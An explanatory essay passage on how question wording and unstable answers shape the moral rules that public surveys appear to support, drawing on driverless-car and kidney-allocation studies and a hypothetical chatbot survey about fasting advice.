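The clearest evidence that answer options can change the moral rule a survey supports comes from research on driverless cars. The Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pairs of unavoidable accidents and had to choose which people the car should spare. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number of people and their age, gender and social status. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choices, as in other conjoint experiments. Visitors could not say that the car should ignore age or gender.

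Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the option to treat people equally. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and asked about one feature at a time. One randomly assigned group had to say, for example, whether a car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Another group could also choose to treat both equally. When forced to choose, 87.7 percent would save women, but 97.9 percent of those offered equal treatment chose it.

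At most 2.1 percent of people chose a rule of sparing women when they could reject it. A carmaker with only the first result could have programmed its cars to follow that rule and reported that nearly nine in ten people agreed with it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, object in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options contained the word "kill", while the new third option spoke of treating lives equally. They suggest that it would be just as accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

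Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans. They reworded the equal option so that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. Awad and colleagues calculate that the equal option lost between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the first from Prolific.

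Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from Moral Machine visitors, who could move sliders after 13 decisions to show how much each feature should matter. The middle position meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common answer on gender, fitness and social status. On age, most still leaned towards saving the young, whereas about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen to treat children and elderly people equally.

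The slider responses are weaker evidence than the huge number of them suggests. Each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier decisions, which may have anchored the answer, and respondents had just spent 13 rounds choosing whom to kill. But the word "kill" may also have pushed Bigman and Gray's participants towards equality. A carmaker could reasonably conclude from these studies that people want cars to ignore gender and social status, but could not tell what they want cars to do about age.

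### The same question on another day

Even with fixed wording, people don't always give the same moral answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependants. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, in a different layout to make them harder to recognise.

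When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On controversial pairs in the larger study, they departed from it about 12 to 14 percent of the time. At the 14 percent rate, a person asked on two randomly chosen days would give different answers about 24 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in that study were perfectly consistent across all six pairs. The other study had only 19 people, so the rates are rough.

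Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair, for example). Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study with many more participants, analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained simple AI models to predict each person's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percent higher for the least stable people than for the most stable, and the errors for the least stable people grew over time. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed too few sessions for the analysis. If the people who dropped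 out were less careful, the true rate of instability may be higher.

Instability matters less for a rule that covers everyone than for an AI system that tries to learn one person's values. Suppose 60 percent of people would usually give the kidney to patient A, and everyone gives their less usual answer 14 percent of the time. A one-day survey would then find about 57 percent for patient A. Random changes shrink the majority but can't reverse it if both sides change their minds equally often. When a system learns from only one person, other people's answers can't offset these changes.

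### Error, close calls and unformed values

Unstable answers could be measurement error. In that case a person has a settled view, and researchers can find it by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Keswani and colleagues found some people whose answers seemed to change at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

Other people changed more systematically. Some began to consider fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should learn from their later answers, or they might have got bored and started using a shortcut, in which case it should learn from the earlier ones. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which happened, and averaging all the sessions would be wrong in both cases.

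Awad and colleagues raise a similar possibility about driverless cars, that the two ways of asking may reveal different sides of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". This resembles the ambivalence Zaller and Feldman found in political opinion. This explanation also fits the car studies better than measurement error does, because random error can't easily turn 87.7 percent support for saving women into 97.9 percent support for equality.

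People can give unstable answers even when their values are settled. A doctor who has thought about kidney allocation for decades may firmly believe that two patients have equal claims. If a survey makes her choose between them, she may pick differently on different days even though her view has not changed. The best rule for her would be to draw lots, but neither kidney study offered that as an answer.

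The evidence so far suggests a mixture of all three. People seem to hold firm values on easy cases, where nearly everyone is consistent. On hard cases, a developer that treats each answer as a fixed preference claims more than the survey can show.

### Surveys written with the people who answer them

Some researchers think developers should involve participants much earlier. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, though they used the term inconsistently. Thirty-eight reported no testing of their materials before collecting data, which the review treats as a lack of participant feedback at the design stage, though some may have run tests without reporting them. Eleven had no author from the country they studied.

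Tahaei and colleagues also ran a pilot survey in six countries, and before the launch they found that "story" could suggest either a factual event or a rumour in Japan. They argue that researchers should design surveys with the communities they study, because otherwise the questions will carry the assumptions of Western researchers. This argument is especially strong for value elicitation, because a person who answers a badly framed question about whether AI should respect the family, for example, may end up supporting a rule she would never have written.

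Developers need answers they can compare, but if people in Kenya and Chile each write their own questions, a difference between the results could come from the wording or from their values. Working closely with small groups also takes time, and the most talkative members may not represent their neighbours' views. The public constitution was a partial compromise. Participants wrote most of the statements but had no say in the voting format, the cut-off or the final wording, all of which affected the result.

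A developer could let small groups in each country choose the topics and draft the questions, then ask large samples in every country a common set of questions. For a few of these, it could give a random half of each national sample the locally written version instead. It could then compare countries on a tested question only if both versions gave similar results.

### From two wordings to two rules

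Suppose a developer surveys two random groups of 500 people about what a chatbot should do when an adult asks how to fast for five days. The developer asks one group whether the chatbot should "respect an adult's right to decide" and explain how. It asks the other whether the chatbot should "give instructions that could make someone ill". Suppose also that 35 percent of people firmly want the chatbot to answer, 33 percent firmly want it to refuse, and 32 percent have no settled view. Three-quarters of the unsettled people go along with whichever consideration the question mentions.

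| | Question about the right to decide | Question about illness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly want an answer | 35% | 35% |
| Firmly want a refusal | 33% | 33% |
| Unsettled, choose an answer | 24% | 8% |
| Unsettled, choose a refusal | 8% | 24% |
| Total for answering / refusing | 59% / 41% | 43% / 57% |
| Principle given to the model | Choose the response that most respects the user's right to decide | Choose the response that is least likely to cause harm |

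A developer that used only the first question would train its model to answer, while one that used only the second would train its model to refuse. Both could truthfully say they had followed the majority. The two models might behave in opposite ways in every such conversation, even though two-thirds of the public answered both questions the same way.

The developer in this example asked both questions, so it can see that support for answering differs by 16 points between them. At least 16 percent of people must be open to influence by the wording. The average across the two wordings is 51 to 49, which is far too close to justify a firm rule. A developer could decide in advance to adopt a principle only if it wins under every fair wording.

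Some people who want the chatbot to refuse might explain that they are worried about users with eating disorders. This would suggest an option missing from the survey, in which the chatbot explains the risks, says who should not fast and then answers. Most people on both sides might prefer that option, much as most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment. However, as in Rethink Priorities' study, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

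Asking some questions again a week or two later would show which answers are stable. Researchers need not repeat many, since Boerstler and colleagues repeated only six of their pairs. Some researchers try to shorten moral surveys by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that this method's success depends on assumptions about people's preferences, and advises researchers to consider how much answers are likely to vary. If the method treats every answer as final, one mistaken answer may rule out a person's real view.

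A developer can preserve the uncertainty in survey results by passing the range of results on to the training process, instead of converting 51 percent into a yes. The grader could then reward both kinds of response about equally, or the developer could leave the choice to the user's settings. For the public constitution, the team could have recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the voters and marked the statements that passed the cut-off only some of the time. This would stop a near tie from becoming a strict rule, but it would not correct a bias that affects every version of a question.

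The developer can show participants the final principle it has written, along with examples of how the trained model behaves, and ask whether this is what they meant. Someone who voted for a respectful chatbot could then see what the most respectful response looks like and object if it flatters people.
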